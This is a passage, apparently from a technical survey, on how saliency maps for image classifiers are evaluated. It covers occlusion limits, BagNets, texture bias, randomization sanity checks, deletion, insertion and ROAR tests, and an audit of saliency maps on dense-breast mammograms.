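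The most dependable option is to change the image and run the classifier again. This can take many runs if the change isn't specified in advance. For a ten-pixel watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect at least 90% of the cases in which changes of up to 5% in those pixels alter the output by more than 1%. Their calculation assumes a limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

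Testing whole objects takes fewer pictures than testing patches. Two dogs require four pictures: one with both dogs, two with only one of them, and one with neither. Ten objects would require 1,024.

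## Cluttered scenes: arrangement and background

Covering objects one at a time can show which ones a classifier relied on, but not whether their positions mattered. For example, one classifier might detect whether a cat is to the left of a dog, and another might detect whether both animals are present. Each gives a score of 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Picture | Cat to the left of dog | Both present |
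|---|---|---|
| Cat on the left, dog on the right | 1 | 1 |
| Dog on the left, cat on the right | 0 | 1 |
| Cat alone | 0 | 0 |
| Dog alone | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

In the first picture, covering either animal lowers both classifiers' scores from 1 to 0. An occlusion map therefore makes the two animals equally bright for both classifiers, and each animal's Shapley value is 0.5 for both. The classifiers' scores differ only on the second picture, which can't be produced by covering parts of the first. A heat map has one number per location, and "to the left of" isn't a property of any single location.

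CAM can hide the relation even more. It requires a network that computes the logit from an average over cells, which doesn't depend on their order. If each cell responded only to what lay beneath it, swapping the animals would not change the logit. The network can therefore detect the arrangement only with detectors that draw on a wide area, such as one that responds to a cat with a dog on its right.

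Suppose this detector has a value of 4 at the cat's cell and 0 elsewhere. The CAM map then highlights the cat and leaves the dog dark, although covering the dog would turn the detector off. Another network could give the same answers with a detector that responds at the dog's cell, and its map would highlight only the dog. Both maps divide the logit correctly, but someone who saw either one would think a single animal had determined the answer.

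### Classifying photographs from small patches

This limit would matter less if classifiers ignored arrangement. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that cannot use it. They replaced many of ResNet-50's 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, so that each cell of the last feature maps depends on a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A linear layer scores every class from each patch, and the network averages the scores over all patches. They called the design BagNet because it treats a photograph as a bag of patches.

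With 17-pixel patches, the network's top five labels included the correct one for 80.5% of ImageNet photographs, about the same as AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, each covering about 2% of a photograph, this rose to 87.6%, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

A BagNet's heat map is also easier to interpret than an ordinary CAM map, because each value depends on only one small patch. The maps showed that the networks often identified a tench, a large fish, from fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in the photographs hold up the fish as a trophy. A BagNet misclassified a picture of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because the edges of some sliced cucumber looked like an apple's. Brendel and Bethge note that five unconnected wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

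One test for similar behavior in ordinary networks scrambled photographs with an algorithm that keeps the statistics of local features but destroys the overall layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the scrambled images much harder to recognize. The algorithm doesn't work well for ResNet or DenseNet, so this result covers only one family of networks.

Another test checked whether separate parts of a photograph affect the logit independently. Brendel and Bethge masked patches one at a time, added up the drops in the logit, and compared the total with the drop from masking all the patches together. For a BagNet, the two are equal if the patches are far enough apart:

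$$S(x)-S(x_{\text{all masked}})=\sum_i\big[S(x)-S(x_{i\text{ masked}})\big]$$

One number per location is enough to predict the effects of covering patches only if the same equation holds for every set of patches. The effect of covering any set is then the sum of the occlusion map's values for the patches in it. The equation fails for the cat to the left of the dog, because covering either animal alone lowers the score by 1, and covering both also lowers it by 1, not 2.

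In VGG-16, image parts more than about 30 pixels apart interacted little. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions, so a single heat map leaves out more of what they do. Brendel and Bethge measured the correlation between the sum and the joint drop, which is a weaker test than equality because the correlation would still be perfect if the sum were always twice the joint drop.

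### Elephant skin on a cat

BagNets show that a network can do well on ImageNet without using arrangement, but an ordinary network might still use it. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. ResNet-50 classified that image as an Indian elephant, with a probability of 63.9%.

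People and four networks sorted the images into 16 categories. The percentages below include only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

A heat map would be a poor way to discover this preference. The elephant skin fills the cat's outline, so a bright area over the animal could mean the network used the outline, the skin or both.

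The same architecture could learn to use shape. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a clue, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the results. Its share of shape answers was 81%, up from 22% for the ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs. A BagNet trained on the repainted pictures with 9-pixel patches had the right label in its top five only 10.0% of the time, against 79.0% for ResNet-50, which confirms that small patches no longer contained enough information.

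Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion about texture. They point out that style transfer also put the elephant skin in the background, so texture covered more of each image than shape did. The transferred textures also contained some colors and local shapes. The human participants chose their answers from silhouette icons, which may have steered them toward shape.

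Burgert and colleagues removed one clue at a time, rather than making two compete, and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories and compared networks with 20 people. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles, but only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid. They conclude that the network relied mainly on local shape.

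The tiles were about 75 pixels wide in the coarse grid and 37 in the fine one. This ResNet-50 therefore depended little on the arrangement of large pieces, but heavily on structure that the finer cuts broke up. This limits the lesson from BagNets, because 33-pixel patches are enough for a network trained on them but were apparently not enough for this one. The false edges between shuffled tiles may also have caused some of the loss.

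These older networks are a poor guide to current ones. With the 6 × 6 shuffle, a ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62% of its accuracy and the newer ConvNeXtV2 kept 65%, compared with 76% for people. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on images paired with text came closest to human behavior. However, several efficient designs, including EfficientNet, still depended strongly on local shape.

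*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) also found evidence that newer models process shape. It trained linear classifiers to separate objects from their backgrounds using the internal values of recent vision transformers. Most of these classifiers still worked on images with randomly replaced textures, so the models contain usable information about shape, although a particular class score may not depend on it. BagNets now serve as a control in such research. For example, *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) includes them among the 86 pretrained models it tests for sensitivity to the arrangement of parts.

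### Dogs pasted into scenes

A cluttered scene contains objects that have nothing to do with the label. To catch a map that wrongly highlights one of them, researchers need to know that the classifier doesn't depend on it. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, created such cases by pasting objects into photographs of places. They combined ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, with ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, and made 1,000 images of each combination. Each object was between a third and half the size of the scene and appeared at a random position.

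Yang and Kim trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene, then checked what each network used:

| Test images | Accuracy of object network | Accuracy of scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scene only | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Object only, on gray | 93.1% | 9.8% |

Guessing would give 10%. A dog is therefore essential to the object network and slightly harmful to the scene network, perhaps because it hides part of the scene. A good method should make the dog much brighter on the object network's map than on the scene network's.

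The first of their three scores measures this difference. If the dog's average brightness is 0.6 for the object network and 0.2 for the scene network, the score is 0.4. TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to a concept such as "dog" and doesn't produce a heat map, scored highest, followed closely by Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad, which averages the plain gradient over several noisy copies of the image, came next. The plain gradient scored low, perhaps partly because its maps have a few very bright pixels and are faint elsewhere, which leaves little room for a difference in average brightness.

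The second score uses only the scene network. It is the percentage of images in which the dog is darker on the map than the scenery in the same place was before the dog was added. A random choice of region gives about 50%. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best. One weakness of this test is that the software scales each map separately, so the dog's brightness can change only because the brightest point elsewhere has changed.

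For the third score, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it to a scene hardly changed any of the class scores, though it still looked like a dog. They counted how often adding it changed the brightness of that region of the saliency map by less than 10%. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient again did best, while most of the other methods made the region much brighter in over 80% of the images. Yang and Kim question the common practice of multiplying a map by the image, because a visible dog can then appear on the map even if it has no effect on the class scores.

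This last test is less conclusive because Yang and Kim kept only the positive values of each map. Suppose the original scenery contributed +2 to a logit, and the dog that replaces it contributes +5 from some pixels and −3 from others. The logit stays the same, but the sum of the positive values rises from 2 to 5. A map of only the positive values would then correctly show a brighter dog.

Yang and Kim also trained ten scene networks to vary how useful a dog was for identifying a scene. For the first, they pasted a dog into every picture of a bamboo forest and into no other scene, so the dog's presence was enough to identify the forest. For each later network, they added dogs to one more kind of scene, until dogs appeared in every scene and were useless for telling them apart. Then they removed the dogs from the bamboo forests in the test images.

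The loss of accuracy stayed between 14 and 21 percentage points while the dog appeared in up to six kinds of scene, then dropped to nearly zero from seven onward. At seven, a dog still ruled out the other three kinds of scene, but the network apparently didn't use this clue. A clue can therefore be present in the training data without affecting the classifier, so researchers who plant evidence for a test have to confirm that the network uses it.

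Grad-CAM and TCAV followed the measured loss most closely. The other methods' results changed much less from one network to the next, and Guided Backpropagation always highlighted the edges of the dog, as the theory of Nie and colleagues would predict.

These results favor Grad-CAM, but they mostly concern false alarms. A method that often overlooked a relevant object could still do well on the second and third scores. Yang and Kim also warn that good results on pasted objects don't guarantee good results on ordinary photographs. They regard the benchmark as an easy test, and expect a method that fails it to fail harder ones too. Domeniconi and colleagues later planted geometric shapes on *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds, but in their test the planted object was what the network had to find.

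### A train and its rails

The surroundings in an ordinary photograph often help identify the object. A classifier might recognize a train by its rails, as the one in Draelos and Carin's example recognized boats by the water. Rao and colleagues point out that scoring maps with boxes assumes the network uses only what lies inside the boxes, so a map that faithfully highlighted the rails would count as an error.

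Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found a possible case in brain scans. Their classifier recognized two types of tumor, gliomas and meningiomas, about equally well, and the two types were similar in size. They scored each map by dividing the share of its brightness that fell on the tumor by the tumor's share of the image, so an even map would score 1. Their method's median score was 4.20 for meningiomas but only 1.73 for gliomas.

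Meningiomas have sharp edges, while gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling. The classifier may have used signs of this outside the marked area, in which case the lower score would not reflect an error in the map. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest this explanation but didn't test it. One could test it by filling in the swelling with normal-looking tissue, leaving the tumor in place, and measuring how far the classifier's glioma score falls.

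Choe and colleagues prove that background clues can make it impossible to outline an object from class labels alone. They treat a photograph as a set of patches and assume that the map shows the true probability of the label given each patch. Someone then outlines the object by picking a threshold and keeping every patch above it. This works only if every part of the object is at least as strong a clue to the label as every part of the background.

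Their example is a duck on a lake. In the invented counts below, water is a better clue that a photograph contains a duck than the duck's feet are, because many photographs show ducks on water with their feet hidden.

| Patch | In duck photographs | In other photographs | Probability of "duck" | After adding 700 water patches without ducks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Water | 300 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
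| Feet | 20 | 30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

No threshold keeps the head and feet but leaves out the water. At 0.5 the outline includes the water and omits the feet, and at 0.3 it includes all three. Once the data include photographs of lakes without ducks, a threshold of 0.3 keeps the head and feet and leaves out the water. Choe and colleagues recommend adding photographs of this kind, along with more that show ducks' feet. For trains, the equivalent would be photographs of empty tracks.

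The new photographs improve the outline by changing what a classifier learns from the labels. Rails would be less useful to a classifier trained on these photographs, so its map should move toward the train. But the original classifier's map was not wrong, because anyone asking why that classifier recognized a train would still need to see the rails.

### Little progress over CAM under equal tuning

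Many researchers have tried to make maps cover whole objects. By the published figures, they made clear progress between 2016 and 2019. The share of ImageNet photographs with both the right class and a good box rose from 43.6% to 48.7%. On CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, it rose from 49.4% to 62.3%.

Choe and colleagues suspected that much of this came from uneven comparisons. Researchers had used different amounts of box-labeled data to tune their methods, and some had tuned them on the test images. Many had also used a fixed threshold, such as 20% of the map's maximum. At a fixed threshold, a method that only flattens the map produces a larger box, even if CAM could have produced an equally good box at a different threshold. The usual score also rose if the network only got better at naming the class.

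To make the comparison fair, they gave CAM and five later methods the same small set of labeled images for tuning, tried 30 random settings for each, and scored the boxes at the best threshold. They repeated this with three networks on ImageNet, CUB and OpenImages, a dataset in which objects are outlined. The table gives CAM's average scores in percent and the other methods' differences from CAM in percentage points.

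| Method | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 | 63.8 |
| Hide-and-Seek | −0.1 | +1.9 | −1.3 | +0.2 |
| CutMix | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| ADL | −1.4 | +2.0 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| ACoL | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| SPG | 0.0 | −2.8 | −0.5 | −1.1 |

Hide-and-Seek hides random squares during training, while ACoL and ADL hide the areas that the network responds to most, so that it has to learn from other parts of the object. None of the five methods beat CAM by more than 0.2 points overall. Using the same central bright spot as the map for every image scored 52.3%, only 11.5 points below CAM.

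Choe and colleagues then used the labeled tuning images, five or ten per class, to train a simple network to outline objects directly. It scored 75.7% overall. For finding objects, training on even a few labeled boxes may therefore work better than using them to tune a saliency map.

*Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the study, used a stricter score and compared the networks only after training had finished. CAM then had the best overall average. The paper also tested heavily blurred gradient maps on OpenImages. The scores, which measure only localization, averaged 60.5% for CAM, 57.5% for integrated gradients, 54.8% for the plain gradient and 54.2% for Guided Backpropagation.

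Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, object that people who use these methods usually have no labeled boxes. When they chose models using only class labels and set thresholds using only the image, localization became significantly worse. Automatically generated boxes recovered most of the loss and gave results comparable to those from hand-drawn boxes.

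More recent methods do much better than CAM. In *TriLite*, Sabaghi and Oramas (2026) report that 77.9% of their boxes on ImageNet overlapped the correct box by more than half. They list 59.0% for CAM on VGG-16, although Choe and colleagues, who tuned the methods equally, had reached 61.1% with CAM on that network and 65.3% on another. *Pro2SAM* (2025), which uses the ready-made segmentation model SAM, reached a 90% overlap on 45.96% of ImageNet photographs.

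Much of TriLite's advantage comes from a vision transformer pretrained on 142 million unlabeled images. Sabaghi and Oramas leave this network unchanged and add a small module that divides each image into foreground, background and an ambiguous region. The ambiguous region is meant for prominent objects other than the target, which are common in cluttered scenes. The same module scored 71.7% when used with a transformer trained on labeled ImageNet photographs instead.

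The training rule for this module penalizes the background region if the features there predict the label. If water predicts "duck", the module could therefore learn to assign the lake around a duck to the foreground or the ambiguous region. The high scores suggest that this rarely makes the boxes on ImageNet inaccurate, perhaps because the transformer's features already separate objects from their surroundings.

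TriLite's maps also don't explain its class predictions, because a separate layer predicts the class from a summary of the whole image, without using the three regions. TriLite could therefore outline a train perfectly even if that layer had classified the image from the rails.

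## Mammograms: testing maps by randomizing weights and removing pixels

Saliency maps are hard to judge by eye on mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. In the scans used for *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, the median lesion covers 1.3% of the breast, and dense tissue looks white, as many lesions do. If a map's brightest spot lies beside the lesion, the map may be wrong, or the classifier may have relied on the tissue there.

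Two kinds of test don't require knowing which part of the image a saliency map should highlight. A randomization test randomizes the network's weights and checks whether the map changes, while a removal test removes pixels from the image and checks whether the classifier's score falls. Researchers developed both on ordinary photographs before using them on mammograms.

### Replacing the learned weights with random numbers

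A map that explains what a network learned should change if the network loses what it learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on Inception v3, trained on ImageNet. They replaced its weights with random numbers one block of layers at a time, starting at the class scores and moving toward the pixels, and compared the new map with the original after each step. They also randomized one layer at a time while leaving the others intact, and repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

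Randomizing the network's weights changed the plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps, but the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same no matter how much of the network was random. Nie and colleagues had already seen this when they randomized only VGG-16's later layers.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In one example, the shape of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, because both methods multiply gradients by the image. Suppose two bird pixels have a value of 10 and a background pixel has a value of 0. With gradients of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5, gradient times input gives 3, −2 and 0. With random gradients of −0.4, 0.1 and −0.3, it gives −4, 1 and 0. A map of absolute values shows the bird both times, although the signs of both bird pixels have flipped. In the experiment, the rank correlation between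 signed maps from the original and randomized networks fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, while the correlation between their absolute values stayed much higher.

Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on how similarity is measured. On Inception v3, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. By that measure, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

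In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to more than 95% accuracy on them. These networks had memorized their training images and did no better than chance on new ones. The plain gradient's maps differed greatly from those for a network trained on the real labels, and Grad-CAM's became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit. Adebayo and colleagues note that if a map stayed the same after diagnoses were randomly assigned to CT scans, it could not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

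"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares the maps that fail its randomization tests to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. A tiny network shows how a saliency map can resemble that output. It slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Each pixel affects nine positions, and its gradient is the sum of the filter weights connecting it to the positions where the ReLU is on. On a plain wall, all nine ReLUs are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, some are on and others off, so the gradient differs and the outline appears, even if the filter is random.

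### Objections to the randomization test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the result of the weight-randomization test depends on the images. If an image contains only a handwritten digit, a random network's map may highlight the digit, and a correct map for a trained network should too. The two maps can therefore agree even when the method is not at fault.

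They designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. One task paired small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. One photograph in each pair came from a group of five classes and the other from a second group, and the label always named the object from the first. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on these pairs to an accuracy of about 77%. In their examples, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation each highlighted only the espresso for this network but both objects for a network with random weights, so Guided Backpropagation passed the test.

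This shows that Guided Backpropagation's maps can depend on the network, but not that they depend on the class. The baboon was never the label in the new task, so the further training may have made the network's filters respond less to baboons, and Guided Backpropagation shows whatever the filters respond to. A network that recognizes both boxers and tiger cats needs filters for both, and in the photograph of the two animals, the method highlighted both for either class.

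Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem in how the test measures change. SSIM multiplies two terms, one of which is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. With variances of 1 and $C = 0.01$, a covariance of 0.8 gives 0.80 and a covariance of 0 gives 0.005. Two maps of unrelated random noise have a covariance near zero, so they score almost perfectly on a test of how much the map changed. The plain gradient of a deep network resembles noise, which helps it score well.

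Like DiFull, the test can therefore rule a method out but can't establish that it is faithful. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes passing the test as a condition that even the simplest explanation method should satisfy. A program that fed the network's weights into a random-number generator and drew the output would pass without explaining anything.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should sometimes change little after randomization. They randomized only the layers of VGG-16 above layer 12 and computed LRP maps. The maps still highlighted the outline of a fish and the contours of a person's fingers, but not the surface of a lake. If the lower layers don't respond to the lake, changing the upper layers can't make it affect the output, so a faithful map has to leave it dark for both the original and the randomized network.

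Strong responses in the lower layers also tend to remain important when the weights above them are randomized. A theorem in the paper covers two responses that feed a unit with random weights. If one is ten times as large as the other and contributes positively, the smaller one contributes more only about 3% of the time. In a ResNet, skip connections carry values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits remained correlated with the original ones. The map hardly changed, which was appropriate because the output had changed little too.

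The same study found that randomization and removal tests can rank methods in opposite orders. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Guided Backpropagation did worse under randomization than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. But when Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 regions that each map ranked highest, the classifier's score fell much more for Guided Backpropagation than for the other three. One likely reason is that classifiers rely on edges, so a method that always highlights edges will mark pixels whose removal lowers the score. A removal test that measures only the top class's score doesn't penalize a method for drawing the same map for every other class.

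Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomization test can show whether a map responds to the weights, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test in two ways. The first averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image, so that a method gets less credit for noise. This made the gradient methods look less sensitive to the weights and hardly affected Guided Backpropagation. The largest difference between methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16.

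The second repair measures how much more complex a map becomes when the entire network is random:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the random network's map, and $\xi$ is the entropy of the histogram of a map's values. Entropy is low when most pixels have similar values and high when the values are spread evenly. If entropy rises from 2 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. A histogram ignores position, so a map that moved from a cat to a dog but kept the same mix of values would score zero.

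The second repair changed the ranking considerably and moved Guided Backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. A map of random numbers correctly ranked lower than in the original test, but not always last. All ten real methods changed to some degree when the network was random, so Hedström and colleagues say that all ten pass the yes-or-no version of the test. Adebayo and colleagues had failed Guided Backpropagation for changing too little, so whether a method passes depends on how much change the test requires.

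Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of the tests themselves, with 1 as the best possible score. No version scored above 0.74, and on ImageNet the better repair scored at most about 0.05 higher than the original. They advise against judging an explanation by any single measure.

### Deletion and insertion

Removal tests don't change the network. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) defined the two most common ones, deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels from the picture, starting with those ranked highest by the map, and records the probability of the class after each step. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order. Average drop uses a map once, as a mask, while these tests use its whole ranking of pixels.

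Suppose a classifier gives a mammogram a 0.9 probability of cancer and a blank image 0.1. Two saliency maps each rank the same four blocks of the scan. Map A ranks the block with the lesion first, and map B ranks the blocks in the opposite order.

| Blocks removed or restored | None | One | Two | Three | All | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
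| Deletion, map B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| Insertion, map A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Insertion, map B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.30 |

The last column gives the area under each curve, with the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1. The four strips under map A's deletion curve have average heights of 0.65, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.1. These add up to 1.2, and each strip is 0.25 wide, so the area is 0.30. A low area is better for deletion and a high one for insertion, so map A does better on both tests.

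On real pictures, different maps often score best on the deletion and insertion tests. One cause is redundant evidence, as in the photographs where a few patches were enough. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) adds that deletion starts near the original image and insertion starts far from it. Maps spread over a wide area tend to score better on insertion because they bring in useful secondary details early, while sharper maps tend to score better on deletion.

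The tests also depend on what replaces a removed pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that restoring an oval region on a plain background could make a classifier answer "balloon", so they start insertion from a blurred picture, which has no sharp edges. They use a constant color for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings. The constant color makes the score fall faster, but some of the fall may come from the strange patches rather than from the loss of what they cover.

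### Pictures unlike anything in training

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average color, and the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on pictures edited the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to recognize the objects was still there, but the original network couldn't use it because it hadn't been trained on such pictures. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) also used random removal to show that part of the fall in accuracy in such tests occurs because the edited images look unfamiliar.

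Hooker and colleagues developed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average color, and trained new networks on the edited images. The lower the new networks' accuracy, the more important the removed pixels were. The researchers tested 18 methods at several levels of removal, on ImageNet and on datasets of food and birds, and trained five networks for each combination.

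They first checked the idea on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information. They removed the inputs in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Accuracy soon fell without retraining, which made this order look good, but with retraining it held steady until 75% of the inputs were gone, leaving only the four useful ones.

On photographs, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than removing pixels at random, and no better than an edge detector. Averaging the maps of several noisy copies of an image didn't solve the problem. Squaring the values before averaging them, or using their variance instead, worked far better than random removal. These two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels, perhaps leaving enough neighboring pixels for a new network to recover the content.

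ROAR also has weaknesses. Accuracy may not fall until all the redundant evidence is gone. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. On a mammogram, a jagged hole could reveal a malignant mass. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) explains that the attainable accuracy depends on how much information the edited images share with the labels, and the holes can carry some of that information.

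The new network may also use evidence that the original ignored. If the original diagnosed cancer entirely from the lesion and the new one learned to diagnose it from the surrounding tissue, accuracy could stay high even though the map correctly showed what the original used.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) introduces a test called ROAD, for "remove and debias", that avoids retraining the network. It fills each removed pixel with a value estimated from its neighbors and adds a little noise, so the edited picture looks less strange and the hole is harder to see. With this filling, the ranking of methods was nearly the same with and without retraining. The rank correlation was 0.84 when the researchers removed the most salient pixels first and 0.94 when they removed the least salient first.

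Some damage from the editing remains, so one can also compare removing the most salient pixels first with removing the least salient first. The symmetric relevance gain is the average difference between the resulting drops in the score. For map A in the example, removing one, two or three blocks lowers the probability by 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 with the most salient first, and by 0, 0.1 and 0.3 with the least salient first, so the gain is about 0.53. For map B it is −0.53, and for a map with no information it should be about zero. Damage that depends only on the number of edited pixels cancels out. But if one order removes a compact lesion and the other removes scattered specks, the two edits may look unnatural in different ways, and the difference in damage this causes doesn't cancel.

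### An audit of 1,345 malignant mammograms

*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, by Ahmed Jaheen, used both kinds of test to check whether maps locate cancers less well in dense breasts. Radiologists grade density from 1, almost entirely fatty, to 4, extremely dense. Dense tissue can hide a cancer, so patients whose scans are hardest to read might also get the least reliable maps.

The scans came from CBIS-DDSM, a public collection of digitized X-ray films in which radiologists had outlined the lesions. The main analysis covered 1,345 malignant views from 751 patients, with 713 views in density grades 1 and 2 and 632 in grades 3 and 4. Jaheen trained a ResNet-50, an EfficientNet-B3 and a ConvNeXt-T to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. He split the patients into five groups and trained each network five times, leaving out a different group each time, so that every scan could be explained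 with a classifier that had not been trained on that patient's scans.

The classifiers averaged 0.755 for dense breasts and 0.820 for the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each classifier passes a single malignancy logit through a sigmoid, so there is no shared vector for softmax to cancel.

Jaheen tested Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion, which blurred a window 12.5 mm wide. He scored each map with a pointing game, in which the peak had to fall within 5 mm of the lesion, and with energy lift, which compares the map's brightness per pixel inside the lesion with that in the rest of the breast. A uniformly bright map has a lift of zero, and each additional bit means the ratio doubles. If a lesion fills 1% of the breast and receives 2% of the brightness, the lift is about 1 bit.

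Grad-CAM's peak hit 58% of the lesions in non-dense breasts but only 44% in dense ones. The table shows the gaps for all three methods, calculated as the score in dense breasts minus the score in non-dense breasts. The adjusted gaps come from a regression that accounts for differences between the two groups of scans, such as lesion type and size.

| Method | Hits per 100 cancers | Hits, adjusted | Energy lift (bits) | Energy lift, adjusted |
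|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −14.1 | −7.6 | −0.86 | −0.15 |
| Integrated gradients | −10.4 | −3.7 | −0.62 | +0.10 |
| Occlusion | −12.7 | −6.8 | −1.27 | −0.56 |

Before adjustment, Grad-CAM scored 0.86 bits lower in dense breasts, which means that the lesion's brightness on the map, relative to the rest of the breast, was 45% lower. Most of that gap came from lesion type. Calcifications, which are clusters of tiny calcium specks, made up 58.7% of lesions in dense breasts and 31.8% in the others. Maps scored 1.81 bits lower on calcifications than on masses, which are solid lumps.

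After adjustment, only occlusion had a statistically significant gap in energy lift, and it came mostly from EfficientNet, where the gap was −1.19 bits, compared with −0.52 for ConvNeXt and −0.07 for ResNet. The regression also assumed that a lesion's type and size affect all three methods equally, and this assumption fitted the data poorly. When Jaheen dropped it in a later analysis, the gaps were −0.17 bits for Grad-CAM, −0.19 for integrated gradients and −0.24 for occlusion, and none was significant.

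Whether to adjust for lesion type at all is debatable. Dense tissue can hide masses, which may partly explain why the cancers found in dense breasts are more often calcifications. If so, the adjustment removes some of the effect the audit was meant to measure. When Jaheen adjusted only for breast size, camera angle and a marker of the scanner or site, Grad-CAM's gap was still −0.51 bits.

### The scan, the classifier or the map

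The gap could have come from the scan, the classifier or the saliency method, and Jaheen used several controls to separate these causes. One control was a map made without a classifier. He blurred each scan slightly, subtracted a heavily blurred copy and kept the positive values, which leaves small spots brighter than their surroundings. This map scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so the lesions there stand out less in the image itself. All three saliency methods had larger unadjusted gaps than this map, but only occlusion's was significantly larger after correction for the number of tests.

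For the next control, he replaced the classifiers' weights with random ones. Unlike Adebayo and colleagues, who tested whether the maps would change, he wanted to know whether the gap would disappear. It did, for Grad-CAM on every classifier and for integrated gradients on ResNet-50, the only network on which he tried it. The gap therefore depends on learned weights, and the shape of the breast or the design of the network can't explain it alone.

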